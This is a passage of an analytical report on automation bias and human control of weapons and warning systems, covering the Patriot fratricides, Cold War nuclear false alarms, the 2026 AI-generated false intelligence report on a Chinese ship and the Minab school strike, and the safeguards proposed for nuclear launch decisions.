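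The Army knew about this difference. Hawley took part in studies of Patriot from the late 1970s, and these supported the view that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because its rules were "brittle," meaning they handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the guidance to crews was not to use the mode. Patriot had it because it was available from Safeguard and might be useful in a Cold War emergency.

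In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. Hawley writes that the Army left the war "very full of itself" about Patriot and began to trust the automatic mode more than it deserved.

Patriot had failed in the opposite way in the 1991 Gulf War, when it did not intercept a Scud that hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Ding recounts that a timing error in the software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Here too, the crews did not know what the designers had assumed about how they would use the system.

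In 1992 Hawley was working on automation in air defense command at Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defense school. After reading the research on people and automated systems, he concluded that the Army was heading for trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. He warned the people who developed the system and its training but "got nowhere," so he wrote a paper.

The Army Research Laboratory published a version of it after the shootings, as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005). *The Human Side of Automation* distinguishes between sharing control, in which the person and the computer handle different parts of a task at once, and trading control, in which one hands the task to the other. An operator who switches Patriot from semi-automatic to automatic trades control to the computer, and it is then difficult to know when to take it back.

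After the shootings, a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told Hawley that the 1992 paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot." Hawley's claim is more limited. He says his field is good at predicting what kinds of errors will occur but very weak at predicting when or how many. Such predictions still help designers, but an Army official in 1992 could reasonably have wondered how large the risk was.

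### What the inquiries blamed

The Patriot crew had followed their rules for self-defense, and the British inquiry did not blame them. It found several contributing factors, including the failed IFF, the flight routes and the crew's isolation from their battalion. It also faulted the criteria Patriot's computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles. Programmers had written these to cover such missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

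The British also criticized the crews' training, which taught them to react quickly, engage early, trust the system and recognize generic threats, but did not focus on spotting false alarms. Central Command agreed that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules, and its investigators found no negligence, according to the Pentagon's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

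The US Army's board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director in the F/A-18 case, because it judged that there was enough evidence after the launch to end the engagement. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them.

The board's full report is classified, but Hawley and Mares (2007) quote parts of it in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*. The board found Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard," and complained that training consisted of "rote drills" instead of practice in judgment. These findings weaken the case for the reprimand, because it's hard to fault a director for lacking judgment that the Army had not taught. However, the director's order was a mistake about a basic setting, which a soldier could learn by drill.

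The Defense Science Board emphasized the equipment and how the Army used it. It judged Patriot's missile defense a "substantial success" because crews had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. But it found the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Batteries could be "very much alone" on the battlefield because the services' systems did not share data well. The operating protocol was largely automatic, which suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly planes. The board recommended giving operators more control.

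Raytheon, the main contractor, read the report differently. Its spokesman told SpaceNews the board had confirmed that the system performed as designed. Both descriptions can be true, because the computer applied its criteria correctly to the Tornado but the criteria were wrong for Iraq.

Hawley and his Army colleagues looked at earlier causes, including what they called "undisciplined automation", the practice of automating whatever engineers can automate and leaving the rest to operators without checking whether they can handle it. Patriot's operational tests had already shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft. Software upgrades did not fully correct the fault, and warnings about it did not reach the crews' training or procedures. Crews then trusted the computer's classifications.

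The automatic mode also gave crews few "decision leverage points," Hawley's term for places where an operator can influence an engagement before it is complete. Crews could mostly either let the system run or stop it. Operators who doubted a classification could not easily slow the process while they checked.

Hawley also criticized his own profession, writing that it had missed "the elephants in the middle of the room." The Army had employed specialists in human performance on Patriot for about 20 years, and they kept asking whether the controls and displays were well laid out while the operators' whole job was changing.

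These accounts disagree mainly about whether better crews would have prevented the shootings. Hawley thinks expertise would have helped a great deal. Ding, who traces the accidents to the way the Pentagon buys software, doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, because they had so little time and information. The Tornado case mostly supports Ding. An expert in that van might have waited a little longer, but would still have had one radar, no IFF reply and no link to the wider air picture. The F/A-18 case supports Hawley, because a director who knew exactly what "ready" would do would probably have given a different order.

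Much of the public account of Patriot's human problems comes from Hawley, who was also defending a warning he had given 11 years earlier. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board, neither of which had an earlier warning to defend, also found that crews learned to trust the system too much.

### What the Army changed

After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, took away their authority to fire even in self-defense. Batteries needed permission for each shot. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask, so this effectively removed Patriot from the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot defended. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

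Arguments for more human control have to account for the possibility that it could slow Patriot's response. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation told SpaceNews that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives in the war, and he hoped the accidents would not lead to changes that slowed future operations. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, thought operators could have more say without adding much time. Neither claim was tested in Iraq, because no missile came after the restriction.

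In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory to study the crews' role. In an email he asked how to establish vigilance at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The study became known as the Patriot Vigilance Project. Hawley's team read the boards' documents, interviewed specialists and watched crews train, and reported that October. They recommended redesigning the system so that soldiers really made the firing decisions, and raising the expertise required for the job. The team then spent about five years trying to put these recommendations into practice.

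After the shootings, trainers added scenarios like those of 2003 and taught crews how to query the system about its classifications. Engineers added a setting called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When it is on, operators must explicitly approve each engagement. It does what commanders had tried to do with standby, but avoids the problem the tactical director ran into.

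The Army also wrote new software to correct the faults that had appeared in Iraq, and tested it in 2006 along with a larger command post for the battalion. Hawley's team took part as evaluators. Fratricides, and the conditions that led to them, were "still all-too-frequent" during the test. Army evaluators concluded that operating the new version required more training than the Army's standard provided. But according to Hawley, the request to release the software mostly did not address these problems.

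Hawley gives no count, so the rate can't be compared with the rate in the war. He also thought the results were undermined because the crews in the test had been poorly prepared. A well-trained unit might have done better, but the unit in the test had received the kind of training the Army was giving, and the crews in Iraq had been trained to a low standard too.

In a later test, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester again found that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard called for. In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not go as planned and crews faced situations they had not trained for. The Army had bought more training equipment but had not adopted the teaching method that his team thought mattered most, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient.

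The Navy had a similar accident in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two American F/A-18s for threats, fired at them and hit one. Task & Purpose reports that investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that action at several levels could have prevented the accident. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The cruiser's crew had more time than the Patriot crews and a direct warning, but still did not use its power to stop.

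### Crews, software and procurement

These cases give some support to the view that control stays with whoever can refuse, since refusing did not require anyone to analyze the threat better than the computer did. In the Tornado shooting, the crew could have held fire, and waiting would probably have saved the plane. In the F/A-18 shooting, refusing only required keeping the launchers on standby.

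But refusing to fire was risky for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. They thought a missile was flying at them, and if they had been right, waiting could have killed them. Presidents who want to launch the silo missiles before they are hit have a similar reason not to wait. The F/A-18 case is a stronger objection to the view, because the right to refuse assumes that people recognize when they are making the decision.

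The Tornado shooting best fits the view that automated analysis settles the decision beforehand. The software misclassified the plane, the screen displayed that classification, and the only check available repeated evidence the computer had already used. The case resembles the laboratory findings on deference, but Skitka's students had reliable gauges to consult and this crew had none. The cases do not show that crews usually accept wrong classifications, because investigators studied them only after crews had done so.

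Control was divided among many people, much as it was on the *Vincennes*. When the Army first fielded Patriot, its guidance advised against the automatic mode, but commanders chose to rely on it after 1991. Contractors wrote the software, officials accepted it with known faults, and trainers taught crews to trust it. Hawley had foreseen the trouble but could not change any of this. The overly broad criteria, the mode taken from a nuclear defense system, and the known faults that the Pentagon left in place lend some support to the view that control has passed to the designers.

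Patriot also casts doubt on official promises of human control. Hawley writes that automated missile defenses had operated for about 20 years under a legal requirement for "positive human control" that no one had clearly defined, and that in practice officials considered it met by "having a warm body at the system's control station." *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) proposes a stricter definition, under which a decision to shoot must result from "conscious problem solving and discernment" and not from uncritically following the system's recommendation. Congress used similar words about nuclear weapons in Section 1638, calling for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. Without a definition like the paper's, the tactical director's order would qualify as a positive human action.

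### How far this carries over to a nuclear launch

The most obvious difference is time. The Patriot crews had between a few seconds and a minute to decide, while a president might have ten minutes. That is enough to phone a radar site, which the crew that shot down the Tornado could not have done. But the *Gettysburg* case shows that extra minutes help only if somebody uses them to question the first judgment.

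The Patriot and nuclear cases also differ in who decides. Patriot crews were fairly junior, and the Army board thought they were badly trained, but they worked with their equipment every day. A president does not work with warning equipment every day, and the warning officers who do cannot fire any weapons.

Nuclear forces also differ from Patriot in that no state admits to having a mode in which nuclear missiles launch unless someone stops them. An American launch needs an order from the president and then several further human actions, so the F/A-18 accident has no close counterpart in that process. A similar accident could happen if an automated system treated an intermediate step, such as raising the readiness of forces, as permission to go further. Someone in a crisis could then authorize more than they intended.

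Patriot crews also expected missiles, and Iraq fired some, so they lacked the strong reason for doubt that a president would have in peacetime.

Finally, the Army had a chance to learn from its first mistake. Within ten days of the Tornado shootdown on March 23, some units had changed their procedures. The change did not save White, and engineers built a better safeguard only after the second shootdown. A government that launched nuclear missiles on a false warning would probably not have a chance to fix its procedures afterward.

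## False warnings and reports, and what stopped them

As far as anyone knows, no government has fired a nuclear weapon because of a false warning. People have rejected every false warning on the public record, including one that showed some 1,400 missiles. The Patriot crews, by contrast, accepted two false reports in ten days. The nuclear record is the best evidence that people can stay in control when machines do the detecting. How well it predicts people's response to the next false warning depends on why they doubted the earlier ones and whether they would have the same reasons again.

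### How often people had to judge a warning

Two false alarms in June 1980 led the Senate Armed Services Committee to ask two of its members, Hart and Goldwater, to investigate. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes three levels of telephone conference. Duty officers evaluate a signal in a missile display conference, and a threat assessment conference starts measures to protect the forces. The third level, a missile attack conference, includes the president, and nobody had called one by 1980.

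In the 18 months to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences, nearly seven a day, mostly about heat signals that only resembled a missile. They held another 147, about two a week, to evaluate possible threats to North America. Only four alarms reached the next level of conference. The General Accounting Office audit *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists five because it includes the alarm of June 6, 1980. The senators' count of four is probably right, since a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), places the alarm below that level.

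Two of the four alarms began with real objects in flight. On October 3, 1979, one of three West Coast radars reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, described the report that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom found the phone call about the warning "chilling" and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes," according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

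In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles in a training exercise, and a computer calculated that one of them could land in an area that included Alaska and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the threat assessment conference call ended after five minutes, once the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. By then the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had changed its readiness, and the president's emergency command plane was rolling.

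### The test attack of November 1979

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD showed a mass Soviet attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. Software that simulated an attack for testing had somehow fed its data into the live display. The system automatically sent the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, without the president aboard.

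In a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter how officers had recognized that the alarm was false. SAC and the Pentagon received some data straight from the sensors as well as NORAD's processed version, and within 60 seconds officers at both places noticed that the two did not match. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars were also working and detected nothing where the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles.

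Brown wrote that the threat conference established in less than six minutes that the warning was false. An Air Force history page, *November 9, 1979*, gives the time as eight minutes. A president might have little more time than that to decide, so it mattered that serious doubt arose in the first minute. That doubt was enough for the staff to decide against a missile attack conference.

Brown also told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. But Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, writes that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews went on heightened alert. Brown gave his account in the same month as the false alarm, though he was also trying to reassure the president.

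Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and Wright repeats the story. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls it a distortion, because NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Before the alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. Afterward the Air Force set up a separate test facility for $16 million.

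### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending filler messages. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In late May and early June 1980, a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route, so its staff could not see what they were sending.

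The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, gives the sequence of events on June 3. At about 2:26 a.m., SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines, and the count quickly jumped to 200. Within two minutes, SAC had ordered its bomber crews to go to their planes and start the engines. After six minutes, the screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and shortly afterward 220 that had supposedly landed.

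Hart and Goldwater report that the officers concluded within minutes that the data were false because the sensors had detected no missiles, the counts followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts had received different numbers. Brown added that duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start because the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output.

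The formal procedure continued after NORAD had found that there was no attack. The threat conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, which is longer than an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off because the conference had opened, even though NORAD had already made its finding.

On June 6 the fault returned while NORAD was running the system in the same configuration to find the cause. Engineers had installed software to catch a repeat, but it did not stop the false message, and SAC's crews started their engines again. In July, Carter put an exclamation mark in the margin where Brown reported that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect 46-cent chip fail again in tests.

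Brown wrote that the June alarms "weaken further my confidence in the computer system." Until those alarms, SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bomber force at any indication of attack. Under the new rule, the officer would normally first compare NORAD's message with data straight from the sensors. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD talking paper, lists this change among the lessons of the alarms.

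Investigators disagreed about how dangerous the alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had "in no way" come close to starting a nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly. GAO wrote that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis," and testified in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." Both judgments can be right, because a launch needed many more steps and yet bombers with running engines and an airborne command plane could have alarmed Moscow. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger."

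The most famous story from this period may combine two of the alarms. The former CIA director Robert Gates wrote in a 1996 memoir that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom phoned again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dated this to November 9, and Gates's mention of exercise tapes supports that date. But the hour and the total, which contains only twos and zeros, fit June 3 better. Brzezinski may well have come within a minute of waking the president, but the evidence is Gates's secondhand recollection.

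### Petrov's five missiles

The Soviet alarm of September 26, 1983, is harder to document because most of what is known comes from Petrov's later recollections. The satellite system misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket plumes and reported one American missile, then four more.

Petrov had much less evidence against the warning than the American officers, whose working sensors contradicted the display. He told David Hoffman for *The Dead Hand* that the operators of an optical telescope could not see a missile, and that the ground radars had reported nothing, though it was probably too early for them to detect one. Petrov also knew that the satellite system was new and had shown faults, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

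None of these reasons was strong, which is probably why Petrov put the odds of a real attack at about even. Five missiles would be a strange first strike, but they could have been an accidental launch or an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership. The system had a history of faults, but its warning could still have been correct.

Petrov had no political reason to doubt the warning either. The National Security Archive (2018) published a speech in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made it the agency's "main objective" from 1981 not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. Other documents in the collection confirm that senior Soviet officials feared a surprise attack in autumn 1983. An officer who shared their fears would have found the warning more believable.

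Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors. By Petrov's account, he phoned them and reported a false alarm. In that version, the warning did go up the Soviet chain of command, but with a person's judgment that it was false. Petrov later told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that the others were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. If he was right, the outcome depended on who was on duty.

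### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report made using newer AI circulated in the US military, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The report described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The public account, which CNN published on September 18, 2026, relies on four people whom CNN did not name.

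Schuler (2026) summarizes CNN's report for a shipping news site in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

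Military aircraft took off, and two of the sources told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board. Officials called off the operation after they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found the chatbot's error. Neither their reason for looking nor the ship's cargo is public. One source called the report "entirely false" and thought it "almost started a war," which is an opinion about how China would have reacted.

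No official has publicly confirmed the story. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and Central Command, which runs operations in the region, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

Keating may be premature in calling the episode a textbook case of automation bias, because nobody has reported whether the analyst ignored evidence against the chatbot's answer. People also misread manifests without AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs crisis simulations at Stanford, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who never asked where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the sources.

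The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. CNN's sources suggested that the familiar format made the flawed analysis look like ordinary intelligence work. In June 1980, staff could tell something was wrong because the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts. A chatbot's error can be harder to notice, because it can be plausible and well written, and everyone on the distribution list receives the same copy.

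Officials also had time to reread the intercepts, since planning to board a ship presumably takes hours. They had good reason to check the claim because it was specific and extraordinary, and acting on it meant confronting China.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and at least 123 of the dead were children. The US military still had not officially acknowledged responsibility in September, when the Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported on the military's new targeting procedures.

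The error seems to have been an old one in a database. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed, but nobody had adequately updated the military's intelligence record of it. No one who handled the target caught the error before the missiles hit.

AI's role in the strike on the school is less certain. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyzes satellite, drone and radar data and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. *Bloomberg* reported that Maven had recommended the school site. It also reported, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, that investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays these findings,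 but its headline overstates them, because AI is one of four reported causes and the Pentagon has not published the review.

David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is very likely, but it doesn't show how much the person knew about the school building. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 90 seconds. Many teams worked at once, so this rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent on the school. But former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely worked as programmed and that the people using it might be unable to keep up.

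The false nuclear warnings conflicted with another sensor or with common sense, and the claim about the Chinese ship was startling enough to make people go back to the evidence. The school at Minab was one routine entry in a very long list, and its outdated record would not look wrong until somebody checked a new picture. Minab is therefore a poor model for a warning of attack, which would alarm everybody who saw it, but a better one for the steps that influence a nuclear decision without drawing attention, such as maintaining target lists and writing the routine reports that shape a leader's idea of an adversary.

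Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, and Palantir has changed Maven so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. A second review of the same old images would probably have missed the school too. The change will help if it makes the software, or a person, look for newer images.

### What survivors can learn from the record

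An unbroken run of rejected alarms is weaker evidence than it looks that people reliably reject them. If the yearly risk of a launch on a false warning had been 2 percent since 1979, there would still have been about a 39 percent chance of no such launch in those 47 years. At that rate, a launch is more likely than not within 35 years. The record is good evidence only against yearly risks well above 2 percent.

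The record also has a survivorship problem. A launch on a false warning could have started a war that killed most of the people who might have studied it. Anyone looking back from a world without such a war will find only false warnings that were stopped, whether the risk was tiny or large. The effect is only partial, because a limited exchange would have left historians to write about it. Still, the lack of failures is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for airliners, because people are always left to count the crashes.

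The *Vincennes* crew, the Patriot crews and the people who approved the Minab target all acted on false information. Nuclear warning officers had better sensors and stronger reasons for doubt, which may explain why their false alarms did not lead to launches. Survivorship bias could also explain part of the difference, because a mistaken nuclear launch, unlike a mistaken conventional attack, might have left no one to investigate it.

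Other cases have been kept secret. The public did not learn until 2012 about a six-second false alarm on May 28, 1980. Bruce Blair, a nuclear command specialist writing in the early 1990s, found that warning failures had continued after 1980 without causing alerts. According to its summary, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, GAO found in 1985 that the warning system was still reporting false events. Much less is public about Soviet, Russian and Chinese alarms.

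How the alarms ended is better evidence than the fact that none led to war, because people survive an alarm that doesn't lead to war whether or not it was a close call. By that measure, the American system did fairly well. Of the 147 possible threats that officers evaluated in 18 months, hardly any went to the second level and none went to the president. In the worst cases, officers had doubts within a minute or so because working equipment contradicted the false display, not because of a hunch. The Soviet alarm ended well for much weaker reasons.

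Luck still played some part. Wright notes that relations with Moscow were fairly calm in November 1979 and became much worse a few weeks later, when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. The political scientist Scott Sagan asks what would have happened if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the false alarm, so that sensors did detect a launch. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) put Soviet test launches at 50 to 60 a year. If they came at random, the chance of one in any ten minutes would be about 1 in 1,000. Those odds are reassuring for a single alarm in peacetime, but less so in a crisis, when each side might be exercising its forces.

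Officials can also learn the wrong lesson from false alarms that were caught. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the November alarm that such events were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them "disturbs me." Brown worried about the opposite mistake, that repeated false alarms would cause people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers busy tracing stray data could have dealt with a real attack that followed it. This can't be determined from the record of false alarms, because there has never been a real attack.

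### If one program merged the sources

If software combined the satellite data, radar data and intelligence into one assessment, and people at command posts saw only the result, they would lose some of the grounds for doubt that existed in the historical cases.

| Ground for doubt | Where it helped | After a merger |
|---|---|---|
| Another sensor detected nothing | November 1979, June 1980 | Survives only if officers can still see each sensor's readings |
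| The numbers made no sense | June 1980, 1983 | Weaker, because the software may turn odd data into a coherent account |
| Command posts had different data | June 1980 | Gone, because everyone reads the same assessment |
| Distrust of a new system | 1983 | Fades as the software builds up a good record |

There is also a strong case for the merger. In November 1979 and June 1980, every sensor was right, and the errors arose in the computers and communications equipment behind them. A program that read the sensors directly would have received no sign of an attack, and one that compared them with NORAD's display could have pointed out the conflict in a second instead of a minute. It could also have learned that missile counts in random multiples of two indicate an error.

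But in June 1980 the fault came after the analysis. NORAD's main computer correctly found no attack, but a device that put its results into messages corrupted them, so even a perfect analysis program would not have prevented the false warning. The officers at SAC could discover the error only because their own lines to the sensors bypassed NORAD. If a merger had replaced those lines, they would have had only a telephone to check whether the 200 missiles on their screen were real.

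Merging satellite and radar data might have made little difference to Petrov's alarm, because the satellite was wrong and the radars could not yet have contradicted it. To reject the alarm, a program would have had to account for two facts: a first strike was unlikely to involve only five missiles, and the satellites were unreliable. Programmers could have included the first but might not have wanted to admit the second. A program trained on Soviet intelligence reports from the early 1980s might have raised its estimate of the probability of attack.

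Extra time would help only if officers still had separate readings to check the automated assessment against. Without those readings, they could phone a radar site, as SAC phoned NORAD on June 3, but only if they had some reason to doubt an assessment that was already supposed to include the radar data.

Officers learned to distrust their equipment by sorting out two possible threats a week and finding that it was often wrong. Software that removed most of those cases, as the Space Force's filter might, would take away that experience. In the Chinese ship case, aircraft moved in response to a merged assessment before anyone found the error in its sources. Officials could still find the error because they had the original intelligence and enough time to reread it.

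## Which safeguards would give the launch authority more control

A president facing a missile warning would need evidence from outside the system in doubt and enough time to use it, as the officials in the Chinese ship case had. Many proposed safeguards provide neither. People who think control stays with whoever can refuse mostly want to prepare that person better. Those who think automated analysis settles the decision want to change what information the president receives and how much time there is to decide. Those who think control has passed to the designers want rules for building and approving the system.

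### Training on the machine's mistakes

Training is the easiest safeguard to add, and experiments modestly support it. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the raw readings before accepting its advice than the others did, though still not everything they needed to. This fits Skitka's finding that training reduced commission errors but did not end them.

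*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends qualification standards that would require users to show they understand a system's limits. It uses Tesla's driver-assistance software as an example of what happens without such standards. After regulators found that the software's design did not keep drivers attentive, Tesla updated two million cars in December 2023 with more prominent alerts. Drivers got a text summary they could skip, but no training or test.

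A warning officer can lose the post for failing a qualification test, but a president cannot lose launch authority for doing badly in an exercise. Staff could still put each new president through exercises that include a convincing false warning and an equally convincing true one. Practice with false warnings alone might only teach a president to dismiss all warnings.

### Making people answer for accuracy

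Supervisors can also tell people that they will have to answer for their decisions. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) tested this on two groups of participants, with encouraging results. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared different kinds of accountability, again with students in a flight simulator. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for responding quickly, or for keeping the symbol on its moving target, did not help.

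A warning center that judges its officers by how fast they report should therefore not expect accountability to protect it. Accountability will also add to the pressure to pass alarms on unless officers are blamed equally for forwarding false alarms and dismissing true ones. Under a fairer rule, officers who made either mistake would have to explain what they checked.

The evidence from professionals is weaker. When Mosier and colleagues told airline pilots that they were accountable, it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots already answer to employers and regulators, so a researcher's instruction probably added little. A president already faces more accountability than any rule could impose, so a new rule would probably add little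 there too.

### Reasons and confidence figures

Explanations meant to prevent blind trust in software can make people defer to it more. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, and did not improve the joint results of person and AI more than showing the AI's confidence did. Xu's dermatology experiments, described earlier, found the same problem among the public but not among physicians.

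Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations reduced over-reliance on AI when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task alone. In a warning center, a paragraph of reasons for believing in an attack would not make checking that easy. A display that marked the part of the sky where radar should already have detected the missiles would, because an officer could check whether radar showed anything there.

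In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that force people to think, such as asking for their own answer before showing the AI's, reduced over-reliance on the AI more than explanations did. But participants liked these designs least, so officers might press for their removal after a few quiet years.

Confidence figures have better support. In a 2006 follow-up to the icing experiments, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter gave 30 instructor pilots an icing aid. Half knew only its overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence change from moment to moment. Those who saw the changes stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a first response that was not working.

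That result supports giving confidence figures for the case at hand rather than a single published error rate. But the pilots could watch how the plane responded and change course, which nobody can do after a launch. The aid's confidence also has to match its accuracy, unlike that of Petrov's system, which gave its highest rating to a reflection of sunlight.

### A channel outside the AI

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are the best evidence for a separate channel, since officers caught them by looking at sensor data that had bypassed the faulty computers. *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025), a post for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, recommends that decision-makers always be able to check an AI's conclusions against independent sources, and that warning systems keep working if the AI fails. In NC3, this would mean that some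 satellite and radar data reach the command posts without passing through the analysis software, even after FORGE combines the rest.

The separate channel does not need to be very accurate. Suppose the AI system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of harmless signals, while a cruder channel detects 90 percent and gives a false alarm on 5 percent. If the chance of an attack was 1 in 10,000 before the signal, the warning officer should conclude the following.

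| What the officer sees | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| AI alarm, no second channel | 1% |
| AI alarm, second channel also reports an attack | 15% |
| AI alarm, second channel reports nothing | 0.1% |

These figures apply only if the two channels make mistakes independently. If one in ten of the AI's false alarms had a cause that also triggered a false alarm in the second channel, agreement between the channels would raise the chance only to about 6 percent.

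The president's control also depends on what officers do when the AI and the other warning channel disagree. If officers had to wait for both to raise an alarm before alerting the president, they would miss about 11 percent of attacks. If they instead reported that only the AI had raised an alarm, they would miss no more attacks than with the AI alone, and the president would know that the channels disagreed.

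Making raw data available "on request" is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, since the students Skitka tested often did not check even the gauges in front of them. A warning screen that shows the readings first, and the software's assessment only after the officer has recorded a judgment, would not depend on anyone thinking to ask. This takes seconds, which a government could spare for a missile launched from another continent but perhaps not for one fired from a nearby submarine.

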